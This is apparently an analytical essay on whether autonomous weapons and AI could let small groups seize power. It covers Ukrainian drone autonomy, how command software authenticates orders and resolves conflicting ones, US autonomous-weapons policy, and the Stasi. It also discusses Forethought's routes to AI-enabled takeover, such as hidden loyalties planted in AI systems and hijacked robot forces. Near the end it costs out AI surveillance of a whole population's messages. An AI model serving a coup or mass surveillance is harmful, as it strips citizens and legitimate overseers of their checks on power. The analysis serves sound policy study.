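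Software is starting to take over the last part of an attack drone's flight too. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. After an operator picks the target, the onboard computer takes control for the last 500 meters and finishes the attack even if jamming cuts the link. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026) reports the company's claims that more than 70 Ukrainian units use its autonomy in combat and that the module makes missions two to four times as likely to succeed. If the manufacturer's figures are right, the same number of pilots could hit two to four times as many targets, but somebody would still have to fly each drone to within half a kilometer of its target. Modules that need no operator were still in testing in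 December.

Large drone attacks can give a false impression of how many drones one operator can control. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the war's most overused words, since people apply it to any large Russian attack with Shaheds, the long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. Hundreds of drones can fly preset routes with few operators, but they can't guard a ministry.

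Recruitment figures suggest how many people an army full of drones still needs. In June 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia had signed up only 14,500 people for its uncrewed forces since the start of the year, about 21% of its plan for the year. That implies a plan of roughly 69,000 recruits. Censor.NET's *In field of FPV drones, Defence Forces outnumber Russian Federation* reported his figures, and Syrskyi had good reason to emphasize Russia's difficulties. Still, Russia evidently expected its uncrewed forces to need tens of thousands of people.

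### Two reports of drones that chose their targets

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers on a battlefield for the first time. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometers toward the front in about ten minutes and then entered a "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked whatever it found. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

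The test was already about two years old. A Ukrainian summary of the magazine's report, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, places it near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which began in 2023, so the date is only approximate. Kokhanovskyy wasn't there. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), the unit that ran the test remains unnamed, and the defense ministry didn't answer questions about it. The evidence for the deaths is that human pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards and saw several dead soldiers and a truck, but something else on that stretch of front could have killed the soldiers.

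InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the technology site Ars Technica qualified its account of the test with "if true" and noted that nobody knows how these drones compared with piloted ones. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reprints an interview in which Kokhanovskyy said "We never implemented it". Ukraine's defense ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though Главком reports that officials are discussing a looser rule with manufacturers.

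The evidence for the July strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia is better, because the deaths were certain and investigators had the wreck of the drone. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian air defense commanders inferred full autonomy from an Nvidia chip, cameras and the apparent lack of an antenna. The missing antenna suggests that nobody could steer the drone by radio after launch, but that is also true of a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that the drone chose the gas station on its own depends on the inference that the chip and cameras were there to select targets, which is reasonable but comes from one side in a war.

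The two cases make it likely that fully autonomous drones exist and have killed people, but they are weak evidence that a few people could run a large force of them. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) puts it too strongly in saying that such drones "are confirmed" to have killed combatants. In the Ukrainian test, ten drones needed no pilots during the attack but did need pilots afterwards to find out what they had hit. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target in a test, but relied on a map that a person had drawn before the flight.

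### The formations that Petraeus and Flanagan expect

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, expects this shift to go much further. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) propose formations of air, ground and sea systems, as large as a platoon or even a battalion, that share information and coordinate without human intervention. They call this "autonomy from launch". A commander would set the goal, boundaries and forbidden actions in advance, and the machines would adapt within those limits after jamming cut communications. For example, he might allow attacks on armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require a human to confirm any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school.

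In such a force the number of operators would stop growing with the number of machines. But Petraeus and Flanagan don't conclude that armies will need few people. They want software engineers, data scientists and electronic warfare specialists to become essential staff, and they think officers will need a new kind of education. They also admit that autonomy from launch exists only in "fledgling form". In March 2026, thousands of drones could find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that people flew remotely. The United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and no force devoted to them, although Chalk notes in *Robotics Age Arrives* that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

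Proponents of removing the operator argue that the side that waits for human approval will lose. Some governments seem persuaded. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defense officials were considering whether to drop the rule that a human must always choose the target, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. These governments would be removing operators for speed, not to make coups easier, but they would also be removing some of the people who could refuse an order.

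### What machines could do in a capital

Of the tasks in a coup, the machines now in the field are best at destroying vehicles. Ukraine's drone units hit nearly 180,000 verified targets in May 2026, by Syrskyi's count, and some Ukrainian drones now strike up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Drones could therefore help plotters deter loyal units from driving to the capital. That may be enough, since a coup can succeed if the other units stay in barracks. But loyal units would have drones too, and the threat would work only if their commanders believed that the plotters' operators were ready to kill fellow soldiers.

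Holding a building is harder. In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, without soldiers on the ground. Ground vehicles with machine guns advanced while drones attacked from above, and Severini writes that the machines then set up a defensive perimeter. Petraeus and Flanagan add that pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed every step by hand, and that Ukrainian infantry later took the ground. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, so infantry may matter less each year. But a trench line is simpler than a ministry, which has staircases, locked doors and hundreds of employees, some of whom the new rulers need to keep working. A drone in Kokhanovskyy's "Terminator mode" attacks everything it sees, so it would be useless there.

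The machines that armies now use in combat can't arrest people. An armed drone can kill a prime minister, but it can't take him from his house, keep him alive and stop him from addressing the public. Plotters usually want their captives alive, because a televised resignation persuades the rest of the army better than a killing does. Ukrainian ground robots carry people, but these are wounded soldiers who go willingly. The robots completed 12,500 tasks in May 2026, and much of their work was delivering supplies and evacuating casualties.

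Soldiers facing a crowd can shout, push or fire into the air, and they sometimes change sides. A drone with a grenade can only threaten to kill people or kill them. Drones would help a plotter because they have no sympathy for the people below, so they would not have hesitated as Alpha did in Moscow. At today's operator ratios, however, a person would still be watching the crowd through the camera of every drone, or of every fifth drone. The operator is safer than an infantryman in the square and would probably find it easier to shoot, but he can still refuse to fire.

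Governing after a seizure of power takes more people than any other stage, though it takes the fewest weapons. Someone has to pay pensions, run the ports and staff the courts, and no army has fielded machines to do these jobs.

### Lindsay's case for more people

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, thinks the search for a small automated army rests on a mistake about automation in general. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay's article from the early excitement over ChatGPT, describes the mistake as looking only at substitution, where a machine takes over a person's job. New machines also raise demand for whatever they depend on. When cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, societies needed roads, gas stations and repair shops.

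Lindsay argues that current AI makes it easy to predict missing information, such as what an image shows or which word comes next. To act on a prediction, an army also needs good data and judgment about what it wants. Both come from institutions, meaning shared standards, procedures and ways to settle disputes. Companies can build AI systems because they operate in an orderly world with plenty of data, whereas war is rare and chaotic, and each side tries to deceive the other. Lindsay concludes that armies that adopt AI will need more staff to gather data, repair systems and argue over how to use them, making them "more reliant on people, not less".

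Lindsay draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automatic missile shield. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only because people keep fixing it in use. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defense system would have had to work the first time, in a war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes. An automated coup would face much the same problem. It would be decided in a few hours that nobody could rehearse openly, and a robot garrison that misread the situation at the gates of parliament could ruin the attempt.

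Lindsay's argument has weaknesses. He wrote before the drone war in Ukraine reached its present scale, and he dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction. The superhuman AI in Forethought's report could also do the new jobs that automation creates, such as cleaning data, writing patches and directing the robots that repair other robots. Automation would then create extra work without adding people who could refuse orders. The two sides mostly agree about how automation works today, but they disagree about whether there will always be tasks around the machines that only people can do.

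Lindsay also expects AI to succeed first in logistics, administration and intelligence, which resemble civilian office work, while combat stays hard to automate. Severini expects machines to take over the fighting while people move into maintenance and training. If only one of them is right about which work machines can take over, an army will still need many people. The worrying case for a democracy is that machines can do both kinds of work, because a commander would then need far fewer people. Evidence from Ukraine offers some support for each view, since its drones do much of the killing and its ground robots mostly haul supplies.

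### A partly automated garrison

Automating only part of an army can make a coup easier. Forethought argues that since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, control over part of an automated army might be enough too.

Under the illustrative ratios above, a garrison of 500 robots would need 25 technicians and, at one operator per 100 robots, 15 operators over three shifts. With q at 0.05, the chance of keeping the plot secret would be 13% if all 40 people knew about it and 46% if only the operators did. At one operator per 10,000 robots, three operators could run the garrison, and the chance would be 86% if only they knew. Lindsay may be right that an automated army employs more people overall, but a commander might still need very few of them on the night of a coup. But the garrison would also depend on people he doesn't command, such as the staff who run the army's networks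 and issue its software updates.

Lindsay's criteria suggest that armies could automate a garrison relatively early. Guard duty at a fixed site has clear rules, a known map and years of camera footage, and no enemy jams the signal on an ordinary day. He names internal security, combined with surveillance and censorship, as a good fit for AI, because strong institutions supply the data and the regime agrees on its goals. In a coup, the map and the cameras would still be there, but the people in charge would no longer agree, and the robots would have no earlier coups to learn from.

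### Strikes and disobedience after a takeover

A commander whose forces held every government building would still need civilians to run the country. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a brigade of nationalist irregulars, and the elected government fled after the leaders of the regular German army declined to fight them. Trade unions then called a general strike, which stopped transport and most other services, and many senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders. Kapp gave up after four days, defeated by civilians without the army's help.

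Forethought argues that AI could remove this defense as well. If AI systems and robots did the work, strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect, because the new rulers could replace anyone who stopped working. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot is about $18 an hour and could fall below $1 as production grows, but concedes that robots able to match people at every task still require major technical progress. It also compares AI with oil: governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes, and the same could happen to a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Refusing to pay taxes would then also lose its effect.

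Partial automation doesn't make strikes ineffective, and Lindsay's point about complements favors the strikers here. If software runs nine-tenths of a power grid and people do the rest, those people can still cut the power, and there are fewer of them to organize. A strike fails only when the rulers can replace everyone whose work is essential, or hold out until they can. An army might well automate its capital's garrison decades before its country automates hospitals, ports and repair crews. A commander who seized power in that interval would quickly take the ministries but then face a general strike, as Kapp did.

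Over time, the commander could use his power to reduce his remaining need for people. Forethought warns that a ruler with enough loyal AI could eventually replace even the people who helped him take over, including his closest allies. He would then no longer have to keep any generals or officials content. This should also worry anyone a plotter tries to recruit. A colonel who joins in return for a ministry is relying on a promise that the new ruler will have no reason to keep once machines can do the colonel's job.

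## Whose orders autonomous forces obey

Human soldiers might follow a general into a coup out of discipline or fear, or because they thought he would win. Whether his 500 patrol robots obeyed him would depend on choices that officials and engineers had made, perhaps years earlier. Those choices determine whose orders the command software accepts, for which units, and what happens when two accepted orders conflict.

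### One order, from the general to the robot

Suppose the general commanding a capital's garrison orders it to close the roads to parliament and let nobody through. In a garrison of human soldiers, a staff officer writes up the order, a legal adviser may read it, and a duty officer sends it to the battalions. Each of them can ask what the order is for.

The battalion then checks that the order is genuine. The person who calls back or compares a code can also ask questions. In Seoul, the special forces' helicopters lost time because an officer wanted an explanation before letting them into restricted airspace.

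Command software could do this check with a digital signature. The general has a secret key, a long number that only he can use, and the software holds a matching public key. The software uses the public key to confirm that the general's key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the order since, which is called authentication. It also checks a roster to see whether this general commands these robots and may give them this kind of task, which is called authorization. Both checks take a fraction of a second. Neither reveals whether the order is legal, whether somebody is forcing the general to give it, or whether the president has dismissed him but nobody has updated the roster.

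In the next step, tasking, commanders divide the order into specific jobs. The battalion commander assigns streets to companies, and captains assign junctions to platoons. People lower in the chain of command often learn more about what the order means. A lieutenant who finds his platoon blocking the members' entrance as the members arrive understands it better than the staff officer who wrote it up.

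Command software could assign every post at once, without a lieutenant. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the case for treating this software as a weapon in its own right. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and sets the timing of strikes can select and engage targets, even if the drones it directs are simple. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, connects around 400 types of drones, but people still make the decisions. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

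A soldier at a barrier makes the final decision whether to shoot a legislator who keeps walking, just as a drone pilot decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon system, by definition, can fire without a person making that decision, though its designers can let a human supervisor stop it.

| Step | Who can question the order in a human force | Who is left when software does the step |
|---|---|---|
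| Issue | Staff officer, legal adviser, duty officer | The general and anyone he tells |
| Authentication | The officer who checks the code | Whoever keeps the keys and the roster |
| Tasking | Battalion, company and platoon commanders | Whoever can change the software or is watching its map |
| Weapon release | Each soldier or pilot | A supervisor with a stop button, if the designers kept one |

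Most of the people in the right-hand column did their work before the general gave the order. An engineer who wrote the procedure for closing roads the previous spring had no way to object to its use in a coup. The software could keep a complete log, which would help prosecutors if the coup failed.

### When valid orders conflict

Forethought describes four routes to control of military AI. The one that best fits a serving commander is a flawed command structure, which gives one person's orders too much weight. Someone has to write a rule for what the AI does when two people authorized to command it give opposite orders, and each of the obvious rules favors someone.

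| Rule for conflicting orders | The general orders the robots to seize parliament and the president forbids it | The president orders it and the general objects |
|---|---|---|
| The higher rank prevails | The robots stay put | The robots seize parliament |
| The immediate commander prevails | The robots seize parliament | The robots stay put |
| Any conflict stops the robots | The robots stay put | The robots stay put |

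A rule that robots stop whenever their orders conflict would help a plotter with one loyal battalion of human soldiers, because it would keep the robots from defending parliament. It would also let any officer on the roster paralyze the garrison during a foreign attack by issuing a conflicting order, so few armies would accept it.

These rules give parliaments and courts no say, because neither is in the chain of command. The South Korean Assembly's vote to end martial law bound the president, but robots at the Assembly's gates would have kept following their last valid order until someone on the roster changed it, unless they had been designed to act on the vote. Designers could also have the machines judge whether an order is lawful.

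Forethought points out that today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and that their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. This arrangement makes sense as long as there is an operator. If an army later removes the operator to save manpower or time but leaves the rest of the design alone, the machine will still follow instructions, and nobody will be checking whether they are lawful. The army could end up with a flawed command structure without anyone having chosen it.

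### Why an army might adopt a flawed design

Leaders might ask for machines that obey them, and a head of state can present the demand as ordinary constitutional practice. Even a leader who is not planning a coup has reason to want such machines if he dislikes obstruction, and his successor would inherit them.

A general can make a different, militarily sound argument for robots that obey him alone. Links to headquarters fail in war, and Petraeus and Flanagan want formations that can keep fighting when that happens. That requires letting the commander on the spot act without confirmation from the capital, which would also let him act when the capital was trying to stop him.

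Rules for conflicting orders are also hard to write. Laws, orders and ethical norms can conflict, and the law itself may be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when the president's lawyers and the legislature's lawyers disagree. A machine may not know enough about the situation to judge. Forethought adds that people may not trust AI to overrule an officer, and that a plotter could use AI to write a legal justification the machines would accept. A drafting committee that can't agree may write "follow the law and the commander-in-chief" and put off deciding which takes priority, as happens at the start of one of Forethought's scenarios.

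War makes all of this worse, since a government that fears losing will put up with a badly vetted system. Some evidence suggests that safeguards already lag behind development in peacetime. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 positions by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles mostly cover reliability and oversight, so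 the survey is weak evidence about command structures in particular. But there are probably just as few people to catch a flaw in a command structure.

Forethought doesn't expect military AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because legislators, lawyers and journalists will scrutinize it. Leaders' interests also conflict. A president has good reason to object to robots that obey only a general, and generals would object to robots that bypass them. This rivalry could produce a sensible design in which neither can act alone, or it could produce a vague compromise.

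### Control without rank

Forethought's other routes matter less for a commander in office, because they don't depend on the authority he already has. An officer would benefit from a secret loyalty only if he had an ally at the company that made the underlying AI. The danger depends on whether testers can find hidden loyalties as fast as developers can hide them. Forethought thinks testers may fall behind if one company has a long lead, since an army might then have to rely on that company to check its own product.

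Hackers could take over robots that were uncompromised when the army bought them. This would be difficult because armies use many kinds of equipment, and an attacker would have to break into many systems at once. Forethought replies that AI may design most future weapons, and if it reuses the same software across them, one flaw could affect a large part of the force. An attacker also wouldn't need to control everything, because he could disable some machines and use the rest.

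A plotter who built a private force would not need the existing army. Forethought imagines an officer with a personal guard, or a company that converts its factories to make weapons. Building a force large enough to challenge an army would require AI that could design and manufacture weapons almost unaided, so this is the most speculative of the routes. A general who used a procurement budget to buy a few hundred ordinary drones for "headquarters security" would be a more familiar problem.

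### Colonels lose power and presidents gain it

If command software were sound, it would make some kinds of coup very difficult. Three historical cases give a rough idea of which.

The four generals who took Algiers in 1961 had retired, so they would have had no valid keys to command a robotic army. They would have needed serving officers to sign orders for them, and each of those officers would have had authority over only his own units. De Gaulle had to win over the conscripts with a broadcast. With a robotic army, he could have removed the disloyal officers from the roster, provided the link from Paris worked.

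In Moscow in 1991, only Gorbachev outranked the plotters, and he was cut off in Crimea. The vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that Gorbachev was ill and declared himself acting president. Command software would need a rule for when a president can no longer serve, and whoever could certify that would be able to transfer control of the army. Robots that obeyed only the chain of command would not have gone over to Yeltsin, as some tank crews did, because he had no place in it. So strict authentication, which would have hurt the plotters in Algiers, would probably have helped those in Moscow.

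In the Seoul case, Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief, so his orders would have passed authentication, and robots would not have stalled as Colonel Cho did. But officers said he gave some instructions by telephone, which made them easier to deny. He might have hesitated if he could have moved the troops only with a signed order that nobody could later deny.

Mutineers and junior officers lose the most ability to stage a coup when an army is automated. Rawlings's supporters got him to a radio station, but a broadcast doesn't persuade robots, and a corporal has no authority over robots assigned to others. Colonels lose nearly as much, because software can limit an officer's authority by place and task. A colonel's robots would then ignore an order to drive to the palace unless someone senior had also signed it. These limits apply only to the automated part of an army. Doumbouya needed several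 hundred willing soldiers in Guinea, and a colonel who still commands that many people can attempt a coup.

Generals would lose power to their superiors and gain it over their subordinates. If autonomous forces obey only the commanders listed on a roster, a general loses control as soon as his dismissal is entered, however loyal his regiments are. Until then, he can act without his colonels' cooperation. Whether a coup becomes easier for him depends mainly on how quickly his superiors can discover what he is doing and revoke his authority. A garrison commander a few streets from parliament would need only a few hours, while a general with robots overseas would have to bring them home first.

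Heads of state gain most clearly, because nobody above them can cancel their authority. The people who maintain the keys and the roster also gain, and they may be junior or work for a contractor. Such administrators would make poor coup leaders, because the officers and civilians a new government still needs would have no reason to follow someone they had never heard of. But they would be valuable accomplices, since a general with their help would need far fewer other people.

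Armies could protect themselves by having several people approve any change to the roster or the software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is a small step toward this. It requires a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to code critical for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That review would offer little protection if the reviewer answered to the plotter.

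A country is also safer if no single administrator can reach every robot. The American armed services are in this position by accident. The Pentagon has made one system, Maven, the backbone of its command network, but the Army, the Navy and the Air Force are each building their own systems alongside it. CSIS considers this a serious weakness and wants one government-owned layer of software that could direct any drone from any service. An Army drone could then find a target for a Navy munition that was closer. CSIS is probably right that this would help win a war. But with separate systems, someone who gained control of the Army's robots would still face the Navy's, and one shared system would remove that obstacle.

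### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but it still doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The 2012 version didn't require a "human in the loop" either, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase did not appear in it. The Arms Control Association found the 2023 version remarkably similar to the 2012 one at first reading.

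The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through two reviews. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The officials check that the weapon is protected against tampering, that tests are realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed it under domestic and international law. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles and drones. A patrol robot that could shoot people without an operator selecting them would need both reviews.

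An American general therefore can't lawfully acquire a garrison of autonomous weapons on his own authority. He can't freely repurpose one either, because combatant commanders must use these weapons in line with their design and approval, and a substantially different mission or setting requires a new review. Moving robots from a foreign front line to the streets of Washington would presumably require such a review.

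The directive would offer much less protection against the people at the top. The president nominates all the reviewing officials, and any of them can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the reviews in a case of "urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticizes this provision in particular. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is a departmental policy.

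The directive's rules on control are mainly meant to prevent malfunctions and interference by "unauthorized parties", and a commander with valid credentials is an authorized party. He would break the rules if he gave the robots an unlawful order, because the people who direct these weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the directive doesn't tell designers how the weapon should handle such an order. The reviews may also leave out the software that assigns the tasks. CSIS complains that officials still take the definition of an autonomous weapon to mean the drone or the missile, and wants it to cover the software that commands them.

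In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The deadline passed on 3 September, and no news of the new version seems to have emerged by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued it quietly. The White House also promised a classified annex to the memorandum. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated line of people who exercise control "to accomplish a lawful objective". If the update applied that condition of lawfulness to the design of the software, a valid signature on an order would not be enough. If it didn't, respecting the chain of command would mean obeying whoever is at the top of it.

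### Who would command America's robots

Until now the robots have belonged to separate services. Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September 2026, would put a four-star officer in charge of much of the military's work on autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" and that the Pentagon aimed to establish it by 1 October 2027. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command under Owen West, formerly head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

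They set out the next steps in a memo dated 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon would discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, if Congress didn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth.

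It isn't entirely clear how much the Pentagon needs Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent writes that doing so requires a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig disagrees in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), writing that the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing might need a law.

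The Senate's armed services committee has its own version in section 917 of its draft defense bill. According to the National Law Review, it would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields, a component in each service and authority to run operational tests, but less power over purchasing than Hegseth wants. As of October, only the Senate's draft contained it. The Army has started its own reorganization. Its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, along with autonomous units in aviation, armor, artillery, supply and engineering. He wants autonomous combat vehicles and breaching machines in the field by the 2028 fiscal year.

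It remains unsettled whether the new national command would lead robots in battle or only supply them. In the American system, the services normally handle supply and the combatant commanders run operations. Much of what officials have said points toward supply. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes a command for "building and providing" autonomous systems. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser wrote that the existing combatant commanders "must be able to wield them in combat" and that each region should choose its own mix. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers also expect the services to keep most of the purchasing.

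Other signs suggest that the new headquarters will command forces. The November memo lists "deliver persistent combat power" among the headquarters' tasks. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up a component command, which is how combatant commands usually receive their forces. Special Operations Command already has a task force for autonomous warfare, whose work includes deployment, according to the National Law Review. Special Operations Command is also the most likely model for the new headquarters. It buys its own equipment, trains its own troops and can run missions, but the commander of the region where a mission takes place normally directs it.

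The power to equip forces could matter as much to the risk of a coup as the power to command them. A headquarters that bought the robots for every service could influence whose signatures they accept and how they handle conflicting orders, even if its general never directed one of them. A regional commander would have plenty of robots but little say over their software. The danger would be greatest if one officer both set the rules for the machines and gave them their orders, particularly if every service used the same software. West and Strasiser promised, for military reasons, to let each region choose its own systems, which would make that concentration of control harder to achieve.

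### China's party army

China's People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and it answers to the party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Commanders share authority over their units with political commissars, officers whose job includes keeping the unit loyal to the party. A commander who planned a coup would have to hide it from his commissar or win him over.

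Human loyalty has still been a problem for Xi. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission and one of the country's most senior officers, officially for corruption. If robots accepted orders only from the commission and officers it had approved, Xi would need to worry less about his generals' private views. Any general would find it harder to stage a coup, and Xi could more easily ignore the rest of the party's leadership, which has no soldiers of its own.

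In a democracy, machines that put one man's orders above everyone else's would be a design flaw, and Forethought treats them as one. In China, such machines would follow from the principle that the army obeys the party, at least as long as the chairman speaks for the party. This design would protect Xi from his generals, but it would also leave his colleagues with fewer ways to remove him.

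## Intelligence services run by AI

A general whose robots obeyed every order would still have to worry about human officers elsewhere in the army. Before a coup, he would want to know which of them might join him and which might send tanks to stop him. During it, he would want to listen to their calls, find the politicians and generals he planned to detain, and convince everyone else that he had already won. Intelligence services can do all of this, but it has always taken many people. AI might do much of it with far fewer.

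### Chun Doo-hwan's coup

In 1979 Major General Chun Doo-hwan ran South Korea's Defense Security Command, the agency that watched the army for disloyalty. President Park Chung Hee counted on it to protect him from coups. On 26 October Kim Jae-gyu, the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot Park dead. Prime Minister Choi Kyu-hah became acting president, declared martial law in most of the country, and put the army's chief of staff, General Jeong Seung-hwa, in charge of enforcing it. Jeong gave Chun the murder investigation.

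The investigation gave Chun an excuse to arrest his superior, Jeong, who had been nearby when Park died. Chun also led Hanahoe, a secret society of officers that dated from 1963. When Jeong moved to transfer Chun and other members to minor posts, they acted first. On the evening of 12 December, Chun's men arrested Jeong on suspicion of involvement in the assassination, without Choi's approval.

Chun's agency had few troops, so he relied on friends who commanded other units. Roh Tae-woo, a fellow member of Hanahoe, sent a regiment of his 9th Division to Seoul. Two special forces brigades and two units of the capital's own garrison joined it. The garrison's commander, General Jang Tae-wan, wanted to fight, but his subordinates betrayed him. By most accounts the Defense Security Command was listening to the army's telephone lines that night, so the plotters knew which units the loyal generals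 were asking for help and could call those units to talk them out of moving. General Yoon Sung-min, who had taken over from Jeong, waited too long to call in other forces. By morning the rebels held the defense ministry and army headquarters.

The navy and air force took no part, and Chun won them over afterwards. He completed the seizure of power in stages, forcing the cabinet on 17 May 1980 to extend martial law to the whole country and becoming president that September.

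The Defense Security Command could tell Chun what other officers were doing and influence their expectations of each other, which decide coups in Singh's theory. But Roh's loyalty to Chun came from personal ties. The two had been classmates at the military academy, and the society had had 16 years to build such ties. AI could have done the listening, but it is harder to see how it could have created that loyalty.

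### How many people the Stasi needed

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the best-documented example of how many people it takes to watch a whole country without AI. *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which keeps the Stasi's files, puts the final number of full-time employees at about 91,000. They worked with about 189,000 informants in 1989, one for every 89 citizens, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. Those figures imply a population of about 16.8 million, or 185 people for every full-time employee.

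The Stasi's informants were useful only if officers handled them. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, about 12,000 to 13,000 officers did this, so each was responsible for about 15 informants. Fewer people specialized in political opposition. Main Department XX, which dealt with churches, culture and what the Stasi called the "political underground", had 461 employees at headquarters in the autumn of 1989. The Stasi-Mediathek puts the total at almost 1,500 including its district branches.

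The Stasi watched the army much more closely than the rest of the country. Main Department I, which covered the army and the border troops, had 22,585 informants in 1987 and 2,223 staff posts in 1989. It was responsible for nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees, so it had about one informant for every 13 people, almost seven times the national rate, though some of the informants were neither soldiers nor army employees. This surveillance produced only 59 full investigations and 312 lesser checks on individuals in 1988.

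The Stasi's Main Department I tested loyalty most carefully in the border regiments, whose soldiers had to be willing to shoot people trying to escape. The Stasi's district offices secretly vetted conscripts before the call-up, and Main Department I's officers kept checking them during months of training. The officers had many men transferred because they doubted that they would do what the job required. Afterwards they regularly discussed every guard's reliability with his company commander. The Stasi needed thousands of people to judge whether soldiers were reliable, and a plotter would want to know much the same thing about a battalion he planned to send against parliament.

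### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Suppose an intelligence service in a country the size of East Germany used AI to read every text message its citizens sent. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate below depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16.8 million | East Germany in 1989 |
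| Messages per person per day | 50 | WhatsApp reported about 100 billion a day in 2020, with some two billion users |
| Length of a message | 20 tokens, or 15 words | A guess |
| Instructions and earlier notes the model rereads | 1,000 tokens per person per day | A guess |
| New note the model writes | 100 tokens per person per day | A guess |
| Price per million tokens | $0.10 to read, $0.40 to write | Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, in 2025 |

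The model would read 2,000 tokens per person per day, half of them messages. Reading the whole population's 33.6 billion tokens would cost $3,360 a day, and writing the notes would cost another $672. The total is about $4,000 a day, or $1.5 million a year, which is roughly nine cents per citizen annually. Prices change quickly, but even at ten times these prices the total would be only $15 million a year.

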